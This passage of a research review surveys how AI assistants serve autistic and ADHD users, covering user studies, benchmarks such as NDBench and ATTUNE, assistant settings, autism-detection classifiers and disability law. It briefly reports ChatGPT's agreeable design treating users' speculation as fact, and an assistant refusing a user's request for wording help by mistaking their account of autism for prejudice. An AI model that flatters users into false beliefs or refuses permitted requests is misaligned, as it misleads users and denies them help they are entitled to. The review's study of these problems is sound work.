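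They identified 20 uses, from calming down to writing a CV. In the autism communities, about 35% of the items were about communicating with other people, mostly finding the right tone for a message or working out why somebody had behaved as they did. Another 28% were about emotional well-being, and in these, users often described ChatGPT as a companion or a listener who did not judge them.

One autistic user felt huge relief that ChatGPT did not misunderstand their direct questions the way other people did. This is a single comment, but it counts against the idea that assistants misread blunt people, and it fits the experiments in which bluntness did little harm to answers.

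*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar gratitude among 3,984 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. One user valued not having to mask, because an AI "won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly". Another took difficult emotions to ChatGPT to avoid overburdening the people they loved. A third got help by typing a few words to it when overwhelmed at a public swimming pool.

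Giri, Brady and Marathe (2026), in *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots*, interviewed 23 neurodivergent adults in the United States, most of whom had ADHD or were autistic. Eight used AI in place of human contact, in some cases to avoid burdening their friends. One participant admitted to ignoring privacy problems when distressed, and Giri and colleagues describe a pattern of people knowing the risks but setting them aside when they needed help.

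*Reimagining Support* (Carik, Izaac and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results for AI from a survey of 200 autistic adults about negative self-talk, meaning recurrent thoughts such as "I will never be good at anything". Participants rated from 1 to 5 how helpful it was to discuss their most troubling thought with different listeners. Therapists averaged 3.29, friends or partners 2.79, family 2.29 and AI 2.13.

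The two findings are compatible. Only 17% of the survey's participants used AI for mental health support, so the low average mostly reflects people who had not tried it for this purpose. Among those who had, 74% found it useful. Of all participants, 80% said they had nobody to talk to about these thoughts. Many autistic people may use an assistant because it is available at any hour and doesn't show impatience, but would still choose a person who understood them.

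Ma and colleagues list "reinforcing delusional thinking" as a risk of ChatGPT's agreeable design, which can lead it to treat a user's speculation as fact. The risk deserves concern, but their published examples support it only loosely. In those examples, users warn each other against self-diagnosis with a program built to agree, and one jokes about persuading ChatGPT that it was autistic itself, but none describes having a delusion.

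Ma and colleagues also count some very similar behaviour as a benefit. One user had ChatGPT write a questionnaire based on the diagnostic criteria, and felt the result confirmed "without a shadow of a doubt" that they were autistic. Another reported that ChatGPT first led them to suspect autism, which a professional diagnosed a year later. A chatbot that tends to agree could produce either experience, and the user cannot tell at the time whether a professional would reach the same conclusion.

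### Answers in the wrong style

The complaint that ChatGPT's answers are "overly neurotypical" is prominent in the Reddit study, but few people made it. Carik and colleagues report percentages, from which one can work out how many items mentioned each difficulty:

| Difficulty | Autism communities | ADHD communities |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a prompt that works | 7 | 13 |
| Answers that lack the user's own voice | 10 | 5 |
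| Answers that seem too neurotypical | 4 | 5 |
| Too much reliance on text | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 25 |

These complaints about neurotypical answers come from some 300 to 400 items for each condition, so they make up only about one item in 75. The true number of unhappy users could be larger, since somebody who reports trouble getting a prompt to work may be struggling with the same mismatch. One user with ADHD explicitly connected the two, saying that the answers did not follow their way of thinking, so they needed many rounds of prompting to get something usable.

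Users share workarounds for such problems. One popular prompt tells ChatGPT to act as a life coach and ask detailed questions about the user's life. An autistic user whose mind goes blank when questioned posted a rewritten version. A user with ADHD shared a prompt for a personal coach that sorts the day's tasks and starts with the easiest to build momentum. Another autistic user built a custom chatbot that restates workplace instructions plainly and points out hidden meanings. These workarounds are free, but users have to do the work of adapting themselves.

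The self-talk survey looked at style more closely. Participants wrote 128 opening messages they might send to an AI about their negative thoughts. The researchers sent the messages to ChatGPT and Claude, then discussed some of the answers with an occupational therapist, a specialist in cognitive behavioural therapy and an expert in community support services.

All three practitioners found the answers wordy and vague. They objected to phrases such as "small steps forward are possible", which don't tell a distressed person what to do, and to therapists' jargon such as "gradual exposure". Two thought long lists of options could overwhelm someone already upset. The cognitive behavioural therapy specialist added that exposure exercises can make anxiety worse if they go wrong without a therapist present.

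Their criticism of figurative language is less convincing. The occupational therapist warned that phrases like "a way out" can mean many things to an autistic reader. But the participant had already told the AI that they could not see a way out of their problems, so repeating their own metaphor was unlikely to confuse them.

The autistic participants never rated these answers, and their stated preferences differ from the practitioners' advice. They rated a list of suggestions highest among the conversation formats, at 3.08 out of 5. A short list might suit both the participants and the practitioners, but the survey did not measure preferences about length in that way.

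Participants also disagreed with each other. They rated a factual tone highest, at 3.59, followed closely by a friendly tone, at 3.53. One thought that a machine "should sound like a machine", while others wanted warmth and reassurance. Some asked for detail and others for short, simple answers.

### Wrong assumptions about the user

An answer can be in the style a user likes and still rest on a mistake about them. In Jang and colleagues' study, GPT-4 tended to guess the details of a participant's situation and answer immediately, whereas the student often asked for more information first. Four participants, including the two who did not prefer GPT-4 overall, trusted its advice less because of these guesses.

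Assistants could ask more questions so that they guess less, but seven participants found the student's questions a nuisance. This is a little surprising, given research suggesting that autistic people often consider clarifying questions polite. Perhaps questions feel different when they delay an answer someone needs. Another reason for caution is that the life-coach prompt's questions left one user unable to think.

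Only two participants told GPT-4 that they were autistic. It then gave somewhat less advice that assumed a neurotypical user, but it still gave some. In one conversation it suggested telling the employer about the diagnosis, apparently assuming that the workplace was safe. Jang and colleagues consider this suggestion highly questionable because disclosure at work can be risky.

*Understanding Human-AI Misalignment in LLM-Based Job-Seeking Support for Neurodivergent Users* (Hall et al., 2025) describes a similar problem in a chatbot for job seekers. When users wrote something vague or emotional, it gave generic advice suited to neurotypical applicants instead of asking what they meant. Users who knew more about AI could correct it with explicit instructions. Others lacked the confidence to do so, and some blamed themselves for the poor answer.

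That self-blame matters for all the evidence in this area, because people who think they asked badly will not report that the assistant misjudged them. Interviews and forum posts may therefore miss some of the people whom assistants serve worst.

A few reports suggest that assistants can also mistake a user's purpose. In a comment posted no later than January 2024, one autistic Reddit user wrote that they often asked ChatGPT to help find words. Sometimes it answered that it was inappropriate to discuss autism in certain ways and stressed how varied autistic people are, apparently mistaking the user's account of autism for prejudice.

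In the self-talk survey, participants rated their worry that AI would misinterpret their thoughts and feelings, or fail to understand how they think, at about 3.7 out of 5, higher than their worries about privacy or harmful information. One participant feared that AI might contact the authorities unnecessarily. These ratings partly reflect expectations, since people who had never used a language model were considerably more likely to worry about being misunderstood than those who already used one for mental health support. Experience may have reassured the users, or the most worried people may have avoided language models.

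### Pressure to mask

Several autistic users say they do not need to mask when they talk to an assistant, but they also use it to mask in front of other people. In the posts Ma and colleagues analysed, the most common benefit was translating between autistic and neurotypical communication, which accounted for 86 of the 239 excerpts coded as benefits. One user wanted to tell a colleague that they had already written three times that week and received only vague replies. ChatGPT turned this into a calm message that asked the colleague to take the lead.

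The study's title comes from a user who has ChatGPT "humanize" their messages to sound "less like an AI". An AI-text detector might then correctly flag the result.

The pressure in these cases comes from employers and colleagues, and the assistant makes it easier to give in. Many users welcome that. Without ChatGPT they would still have to write the tactful e-mail, but more slowly and with more anxiety. It would be wrong to blame an assistant for doing what its user asked.

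Over time, however, users can find the help hard to give up. One user in Ma and colleagues' collection relied on ChatGPT more and more until they could not send an e-mail without it. They felt that algorithms were dealing with people through them, and called this "the ultimate masking". Each success seemed to confirm that their own words were not good enough. Of the 50 excerpts the study coded as risks, 16 concerned this loss of one's own voice.

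Twelve of the 23 people whom Giri and colleagues interviewed described AI as a tool for masking. One pointed out that anybody who wants to mask should probably avoid text that "does sound robotic". Giri and colleagues add that such text could reinforce the stereotype of autistic people as robotic. In the Reddit study, too, users in the autism communities complained more often that answers lacked their own voice than that answers seemed neurotypical.

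Recommending masking to someone who has not asked for it is different. GPT-4 advised some of Jang and colleagues' participants to keep eye contact, smile or join large group discussions. An autistic person may find each of these exhausting, and there are often alternatives, such as sending comments before a meeting. One autistic adult whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed had the same objection to advice about blending in. Here the pressure comes from the assistant, and its maker can reduce it while still letting the assistant help people write polite e-mails.

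### Users with ADHD

The Reddit study gives the broadest view of how people with ADHD use assistants, and it suggests that their priorities differ from those of autistic people. About 26% of the items from ADHD communities concerned work and productivity, such as summarising long documents or breaking a daunting task into steps. Only 7% concerned communication with other people, compared with 35% in the autism communities. If these figures are a fair guide, people with ADHD may care less about an assistant's tact than about whether it helps them start a task.

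ADHD users also had more trouble with prompts, as the table above shows, and shared more tips and tools (about 25% of the ADHD items, compared with 11% of the autism items). But this evidence is nearly three years old, and assistants have since become much better at working out what a loosely worded request means.

Many of the people Giri and colleagues interviewed had ADHD. Some had a chatbot summarise emotionally charged messages so they could read them without becoming upset, and others used one to retain the content of long texts and lectures. However, the counts of people who mask or avoid human contact cover all 23 participants, including people with social anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder and learning disorders, so we cannot tell from them whether masking through AI is as common with ADHD as with autism.

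Other studies that recruited people with ADHD tested new tools. In *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD*, Shah, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) built Tether 2.0, an assistant that guides programmers through planning, coding, debugging and review. They meant to survey software engineers with ADHD, but recruiting them "proved challenging", so they sent a recorded demonstration to experts on ADHD and software engineering instead. One engineer with ADHD tried the tool and gave an interview.

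Shah and colleagues report that Tether 2.0 helped with dividing up tasks and resuming work after interruptions. It also creates a new way to misjudge users, because it records which windows are open and how long the computer is idle, and passes a summary to the language model. A long pause could mean that the user has drifted off or is working out the problem on paper. A single user's experience cannot show how often the tool would confuse the two.

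Zhang, Li and Li (2025), in *Understood*, interviewed 12 adults with ADHD and four clinicians before designing a headset to help with live conversation. They identified limited working memory, hesitation and abrupt changes of topic as the main barriers. The headset summarises what people have said, suggests words and reminds the wearer when they stray from the subject. In a laboratory test, it made participants' speech more fluent. The study concerned conversation between people, so it doesn't show whether an AI assistant would misread a digression. Because the reminders present digression as a fault, some people with ADHD might experience them as another prompt to mask.

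*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) describes the one trial that compared neurodivergent people with others. The department, a British ministry, gave 1,000 staff a three-month licence for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. About 70% of them had volunteered, and the department picked the rest at random. It asked the licence holders to keep a diary of their use for a week, and 32% did. Overall, 72% were satisfied or very satisfied, and neurodiverse staff were significantly more satisfied than their colleagues.

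This result is encouraging but tentative. Edwards (2025), in *Why accessibility might be AI's biggest breakthrough*, reports that the difference in satisfaction was significant at the 90% confidence level, below the usual 95%. The department also compared satisfaction by age, gender, grade and other characteristics. At the 90% level, about one in ten such comparisons would look significant by chance.

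The trial also measured satisfaction rather than misjudgement. The most common diary entries were for transcribing or summarising meetings and for writing e-mails, and summarising a meeting gives an assistant few chances to misjudge the user. The finding makes it less likely that assistants generally serve neurodivergent staff worse, but a person could be satisfied with Copilot's summaries and still get patronising answers when they ask a chatbot about their private life.

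The evidence on ADHD comes from several hundred Reddit items, some members of a group of 23 interviewees, one software engineer, and staff grouped only under neurodiversity in the Copilot results. Many of the 200 autistic adults in the self-talk survey also had ADHD, but the results do not separate them. No survey of similar size seems to have asked people with ADHD how assistants treat them.

### How common are these problems?

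Forum posts cannot show how often ChatGPT helps or harms users, because nobody knows how many people had the same experiences and did not post. Ma and colleagues coded 239 excerpts as benefits and 50 as risks, but people who use a program every day have more to post about than those who tried it once. Some autistic users had also stopped using ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to how it responded to them, such as its environmental impact.

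The posts are uncertain evidence about individuals too. Researchers cannot check whether a poster is autistic, or whether an AI wrote or edited the post. Carik and colleagues paraphrased the Reddit comments to protect people's privacy, so the wording is not exactly the users' own. None of the team identified as neurodivergent, and they acknowledge a risk of misrepresenting people who are.

Interviews allow follow-up questions, but the groups are small and selected. Jang and colleagues' recruitment notices mentioned the chance to try chatbots similar to ChatGPT, which would attract people already curious about them. *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI “Power Users”* (Glazko, Cha and colleagues, 2025) presents the experiences of neurodivergent people who use generative AI heavily. These enthusiasts are better able to explain clever uses than to represent other people.

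Even random samples this small would leave a lot of doubt. If 9 out of 11 randomly chosen autistic workers preferred GPT-4, the share among all autistic workers could plausibly be from 48% to 98%. For the 12 out of 23 who described AI as a tool for masking, the range would be 31% to 73%. The self-talk survey is large enough for narrower estimates, but it admitted only people who experienced negative self-talk, who may be lonelier or more anxious than other autistic adults.

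The studies also leave out many neurodivergent people. Ma and colleagues note that the posts they studied come from fluent writers who are comfortable with technology, and they call for research with non-speaking people and those who need more support. Most participants in the self-talk survey were white, and all lived in the United States.

Of these studies, only the Copilot trial included a neurotypical comparison group. Neurotypical users may well share many of the complaints, since long, vague answers and forgotten instructions annoy people in general. They may also share the praise, since the adults in Vecchione and colleagues' general sample valued much the same things. A problem can be serious for neurodivergent users without being specific to them, in which case the remedy might be a better assistant for everyone.

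Finally, users can report only what they notice. None of Jang and colleagues' participants could have known whether a neurotypical coworker asking the same question would have received the same advice about eye contact.

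## Accommodations: what has been tried and what the tests show

Many neurodivergent users write their own instructions to get more usable answers from an assistant. Researchers have tested versions of these instructions, and AI companies offer settings that do some of the same things. The tests suggest that telling a model how to behave works better than telling it what kind of person the user is. But no neurodivergent person rated the answers in either of the two main experiments, so it is unknown whether neurodivergent users would prefer those answers.

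### NDBench: profiles with and without instructions

NDBench, the benchmark by Gupta and Buryi, compares 576 answers written with an empty system prompt, with a neurodivergent profile, or with the profile plus four instructions. The instructions told the model to:

- use headings, lists and short labelled sections
- divide tasks into concrete steps, starting with the easiest
- offer other strategies instead of advising the user to mask, even if the user asks how to conform
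- briefly acknowledge the user's experience before giving practical advice

The profile alone hardly affected how strongly the answers encouraged masking, which was scored out of 4. When the instructions were added, the average score was 44% lower than with an empty prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.31 instead of 0.56) and 36% lower for GPT-5 (0.50 instead of 0.78). Elsewhere, the paper gives the final scores as 0.29 and 0.40, which would make both reductions nearly 50%.

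In one request, a user whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" asks how to force themselves to act more normal. With an empty prompt, both models gave tips on behaving like a neurotypical person in meetings. With the instructions, both rejected the premise, and one proposed "a translation system" for turning vague social cues into something the user can observe. The second response is kinder and may be more useful, but it isn't what the user asked for, and someone whose job depends on the next meeting may want the tips as well.

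The experiment mainly shows that the models followed instructions, because the prompt told them not to advise masking and the judges then scored how much of that advice remained. Gupta and Buryi did not test the instructions without a profile, so they cannot say whether a model needs to know the user's diagnosis. That comparison would matter most to users who would rather keep their diagnosis private.

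The instructions also made answers about 84 tokens (22%) longer than with an empty prompt. The profile alone added about 39 tokens. The extra detail might help users who need every step spelled out but tire those who want one number.

Gupta and Buryi measured how well the two judging models agreed with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how much the two judges' scores differ, and D_e is how much they would differ by chance. Alpha is 1 when the judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Gupta and Buryi decided beforehand to rely only on measures with an alpha of at least 0.67. Two of the six qualified: encouragement of masking and quality of validation (how well an answer acknowledges the user's experience). Their alphas are 0.835 and 0.735 in the paper's text but 0.808 and 0.700 in its table. Both measures pass either way,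 but the mismatch is another reason to treat the figures as approximate.

The other four measures were infantilisation, stereotyping, refusal and pathologisation (treating a neurotype as an illness). Infantilisation had an alpha of −0.70, probably because one judge scored it consistently higher than the other. The other three had alphas close to 0, which can happen when nearly every answer gets the same score. The judges disagreed too much on these measures for the generally low scores to support Gupta and Buryi's argument that models are not broadly patronising.

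### ATTUNE: adapting to individual preferences

The ATTUNE project, by Muniganti and colleagues, adapts a model to a user's preferences. A profile rates the user from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions: literalness, length, metaphor, visual complexity, pace, how openly the assistant names emotions, and how far it avoids giving orders. A fixed table converts the ratings into instructions. For example, a 4 or 5 for literalness becomes an instruction to use direct language and avoid idioms. A separate rule forbids advice to make eye contact, make small talk or suppress *stimming*, the repetitive movements that many autistic people find calming.

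Muniganti and colleagues further trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model that anyone can download, on 1,447 examples. For 903 of these, a keyword program guessed a preference profile from a Reddit post, and Gemma wrote an answer to suit it. In a manual check, the guesses were right only half the time. The other 544 examples came from a collection of sentences that experts had labelled for prejudice against autistic people.

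The researchers then tested four versions of the system on ten situations and four profiles, which produced 160 answers, or 40 per version. A language model scored them from 1 to 5:

| Measure | No profile | Profile | Profile and masking rule | Profile, masking rule and extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.05 | 3.35 | 3.27 | 3.52 |
| Respect for autonomy | 3.31 | 3.63 | 3.61 | 3.66 |
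| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.19 | 3.15 | 3.29 |
| Insufficient answers | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% | 2.5% |

Helpfulness scores fell by a full point. Muniganti and colleagues respond that this measure rewards thorough answers, even when the user's profile calls for short ones. The objection is fair, but some of the adapted answers were very thin. When a user asked about their rights at work, ATTUNE's answer mentioned the Equality Act 2010 and the option of asking for reasonable adjustments, but didn't explain what to ask for or how. Muniganti and colleagues suggest adding further detail in a section that users can choose to open, which would probably solve this problem.

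Most of the adaptation came from the instructions in the prompt. A rough measure of how much the model adjusted is the standard deviation of average answer length across the four profiles. It rose from 81 to 919 with the profile alone and was 888 after the extra training. The training's clearest benefit was reducing insufficient answers from five in 40 to one. Users might therefore get much of the effect by writing their preferences into an ordinary assistant's settings.

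ATTUNE is an early prototype that autistic people neither helped design nor tried. Muniganti and colleagues call the lack of co-design its most significant limitation.

### Settings in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

ChatGPT has the widest choice of ready-made styles. OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* lists a default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. In one example, somebody read a user's message an hour ago and hasn't replied, and the user asks whether they are overthinking it. The default answer reassures them that it is normal to start "spiraling". The Efficient answer begins, "You are assuming intent from silence." Some autistic users would find this a relief, and others would find it cold.

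Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that OpenAI added four ChatGPT controls in December 2025, for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Each can be set to more, less or default. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that turning down the warmth makes the tone more neutral without changing the length of answers. None of the controls covers length, figurative language or how many questions ChatGPT asks at once, so users have to state those preferences in written instructions.

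The settings can also conflict. In *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, Komando (2026) warns that an old instruction to be supportive can weaken or override a blunter style. The chosen style doesn't apply to e-mails that ChatGPT drafts, so users who want a draft to sound like them must ask for that separately. It also doesn't change ChatGPT's safety rules. A user who chooses Efficient will get shorter answers, but there is no reason to expect the safety router to interpret the user's own short messages differently.

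Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* announces that three of Claude's ready-made styles, Concise, Explanatory and Formal, are being removed, along with the menu for choosing them. Styles that users made themselves become *skills*, sets of instructions that stay off until the user switches them on. Users can instead write general instructions that apply to every conversation. These are more flexible than a preset, but somebody who relied on Concise must now describe what they liked about it. This will be hardest for people who already struggle to write prompts, a common complaint in the ADHD forums that Carik and colleagues studied.

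Gemini users can save preferences in the settings or ask Gemini to remember them during a chat. This feature is currently unavailable to users under 18 and in Gemini Live, the voice mode (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). Gemini in Google's office programs uses separate instructions, which do not sync with those in the Gemini app, according to Google's *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions*. Users may therefore have to state a preference twice. In September, Google extended the office instructions to Drive, Chat, Slides, Sheets and Gmail (*Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps*, 2026).

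Even a well-chosen setting may not keep having the same effect. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* says that tone or style may change when a new model replaces an old one. In January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to its *Model release notes*. Since October, GPT-6 has been able to choose when to add visuals and interactive elements to an answer, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Anyone who finds busy layouts tiring may have to adjust their instructions again.

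None of the three companies seems to have published a test of these settings with neurodivergent users.

### NeuroBridge: training neurotypical people

Haroon and colleagues tried to change how neurotypical people communicate, because autistic people already do most of the adapting. In NeuroBridge, the user types a message to an AI character, and the program offers three rewordings. The user picks the one they think will be clearest. If they choose "Is there a way to speed up a vision model?", the character asks if they want to know whether it is possible or how to do it. The program then explains the ambiguity and suggests a better wording.

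The three autistic students on the advisory board recommended that the character ask "Do you mean X or Y?" instead of guessing, because this is how they handle uncertainty themselves. An assistant could ask the same kind of question when a request is ambiguous, though most of the autistic workers in Jang and colleagues' study found an adviser's questions a nuisance.

The 12 participants, aged 18 to 34, rated the session on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.83 for whether it had helped them recognise differences in communication, and 5.58 for whether it would influence their future conversations with autistic people. They gave these ratings immediately after the session, and the researchers had not measured their understanding beforehand, so it is unclear how much they learned or whether they will behave differently.

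Some participants also formed a stereotype from the exercise. One judged the character's comprehension "a bit below average" because it took common metaphors literally. Participants tended to agree that social skills training can benefit autistic people (5.33), so even after the exercise they did not fully accept that the responsibility is shared.

The part about bluntness worked least well. Several participants called the character's supposedly blunt messages neutral or factual. The language model may have written weak examples, but the reaction also fits Sasson and colleagues' finding that raters who read only a transcript showed no bias against autistic speakers.

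A similar exercise might help the people who rate models' answers or review flagged conversations. Nobody appears to have tried this.

### Who does the work, and what could go wrong

| Option | Who does most of the work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a preference | The user | People who can't easily describe what they need get the least help |
| Disclosing a diagnosis | The user | Stereotyped advice and loss of privacy |
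| Inferring neurotype from text | The company | Wrong guesses and profiling without consent |
| Changing the default for everyone | The company | Other users get answers that suit them less well |
| Testing classifiers by group | The company and volunteers | Leaks or misuse of information about diagnoses |
| Human review | The company's reviewers, and users who appeal | Reviewers repeat the mistake, and a stranger reads the conversation |

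For users who know what they want, the safest option is to state a preference, such as "Give the answer first, in one sentence", without mentioning a diagnosis. Disclosing a diagnosis risks the stereotyped advice that Wohn and colleagues measured, and NDBench gives little reason to think that disclosure alone prevents bad advice. Disclosure is still sometimes necessary, as when an autistic employee asks about their rights at work and has to mention the disability to get a useful answer.

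A company could spare users this work by guessing who is autistic from how they write. Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues (2024) describe in *Addendum* how they built a program to do this. They collected 6.5 million tweets from people who used the hashtag #ActuallyAutistic and from a comparison group, and the program classified single tweets with 73% accuracy. But they had not obtained explicit consent from the tweets' writers, and they feared that insurers, universities, employers or governments could use such a program to profile people. They deleted the data and the models, and advised other researchers to pause similar work.

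A companion commentary, *Ethics of the Use of Social Media as Training Data* (2024), argues that ethics board approval is not enough for such projects, which also need the community's consent to building the program at all and each person's consent to the use of their data. *Enhancing ASD detection accuracy* describes another program built on tweets from people who mentioned autism in their profiles.

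Most guesses that a user is autistic would also be wrong. Suppose that 1 in 45 adults is autistic and that a program is right 73% of the time for both autistic and non-autistic users. Among 4,500 users, it would correctly flag 73 of the 100 autistic people and wrongly flag 1,188 of the other 4,400, so about 94% of the people it flagged would not be autistic. Even a perfect program would not show whether a particular autistic user wants a longer or shorter answer.

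Inferring a preference is less intrusive than inferring a diagnosis. If a user keeps asking for shorter answers, the assistant can offer to make future answers shorter. Muniganti and colleagues propose that users be able to see and correct every rating in their profile, which limits the harm from a wrong guess.

Changing the default helps people who never open the settings, including those who do not know they are neurodivergent. It works best for changes that barely inconvenience other users, such as taking a plain request at face value, or not recommending eye contact to somebody who only asked how to prepare for a meeting. NDBench's full set of instructions would be a poor default because many people would not want the extra length and headings. A strict ban on masking advice would also make it harder for autistic users to get help when they want to meet an interviewer's expectations.

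None of these changes to answers would correct a biased classifier. A company could test whether a distress classifier misjudges autistic people by recruiting autistic and non-autistic volunteers, establishing independently that they are not in distress, and comparing how often the classifier flags each group. It would need about 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 1% and 3%, which a large company could afford. The volunteers' diagnoses are sensitive, but the company could keep them separate from its products and delete them after the test. If it found a gap, it could add harmless messages in the misjudged style to the classifier's training data without needing to know which ordinary users are autistic.

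Human review is most valuable where a mistake has serious consequences, such as an alert to a relative or the loss of an account. The reviewer should not be told that the classifier is probably right, and the user needs a chance to explain what they meant. ChatGPT's age check lets adults overturn a wrong prediction, but they have to prove their age, so an appeal shifts some of the work back to the person the system misjudged.

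### Legal duties to accommodate

Disability law might require some of these accommodations, but no court or regulator in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union seems to have decided whether an assistant's tone, or its misjudgement of neurodivergent users, breaks the law.

The Americans with Disabilities Act covers impairments that substantially limit a major life activity, such as concentrating or communicating. It requires businesses open to the public to make "reasonable modifications" to their practices for disabled customers, unless these would fundamentally alter the service. Appeals courts disagree about whether this applies to businesses that exist only online. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, which is covered by the Ninth Circuit, and that court has required a connection to a physical place. A claim against an assistant's maker might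 therefore fail there before a judge considered how the assistant treats people. Employers have a separate duty to accommodate disabled staff, so an employee who has to use an assistant at work may have a stronger claim against the employer.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 is broader. Under section 20, service providers and employers must take reasonable steps when one of their practices puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, which the Act defines as more than minor or trivial. Service providers must consider disabled people's needs before anyone complains. Section 15 prohibits treating somebody unfavourably because of something that arises from their disability, which could include blunt writing, unless the treatment is justified. But section 15 does not apply if the company did not know about the disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know. A user who keeps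 a diagnosis private to avoid stereotyped advice may therefore weaken a later claim under this section.

The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to a list of products and services that includes e-books, consumer banking and online sales. The list does not name chat assistants, though selling a subscription to one online probably counts as online sales. The Act's requirements mostly concern whether disabled people can perceive, operate and understand a service, and they set no standard for an assistant's tone. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit a disability to distort somebody's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm, but unwanted reassurance would fall far short of that threshold.

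EU data protection law applies more directly to inferring neurotype. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of sensitive data, including health data, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that these restrictions also cover information that reveals sensitive facts indirectly. A company that inferred autism from chats would probably need the user's explicit consent or another exception in the law. Muniganti and colleagues think even a profile of communication preferences can reveal a disability, and recommend storing it only on the user's device. In the student project *Profiling Bias in LLMs, LMMs, and LRMs*, Bolarín-Miró argues that these EU laws should together protect neurodivergent users of ChatGPT, and calls for reform of how such systems profile people.

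If a case did reach court, a company could argue that its style settings are already a reasonable adjustment. That defence would be plausible against a complaint about long or overly warm answers, but much weaker against one about a classifier that the settings do not affect. The Newby ruling offers little guidance because it did not decide the question of discrimination.
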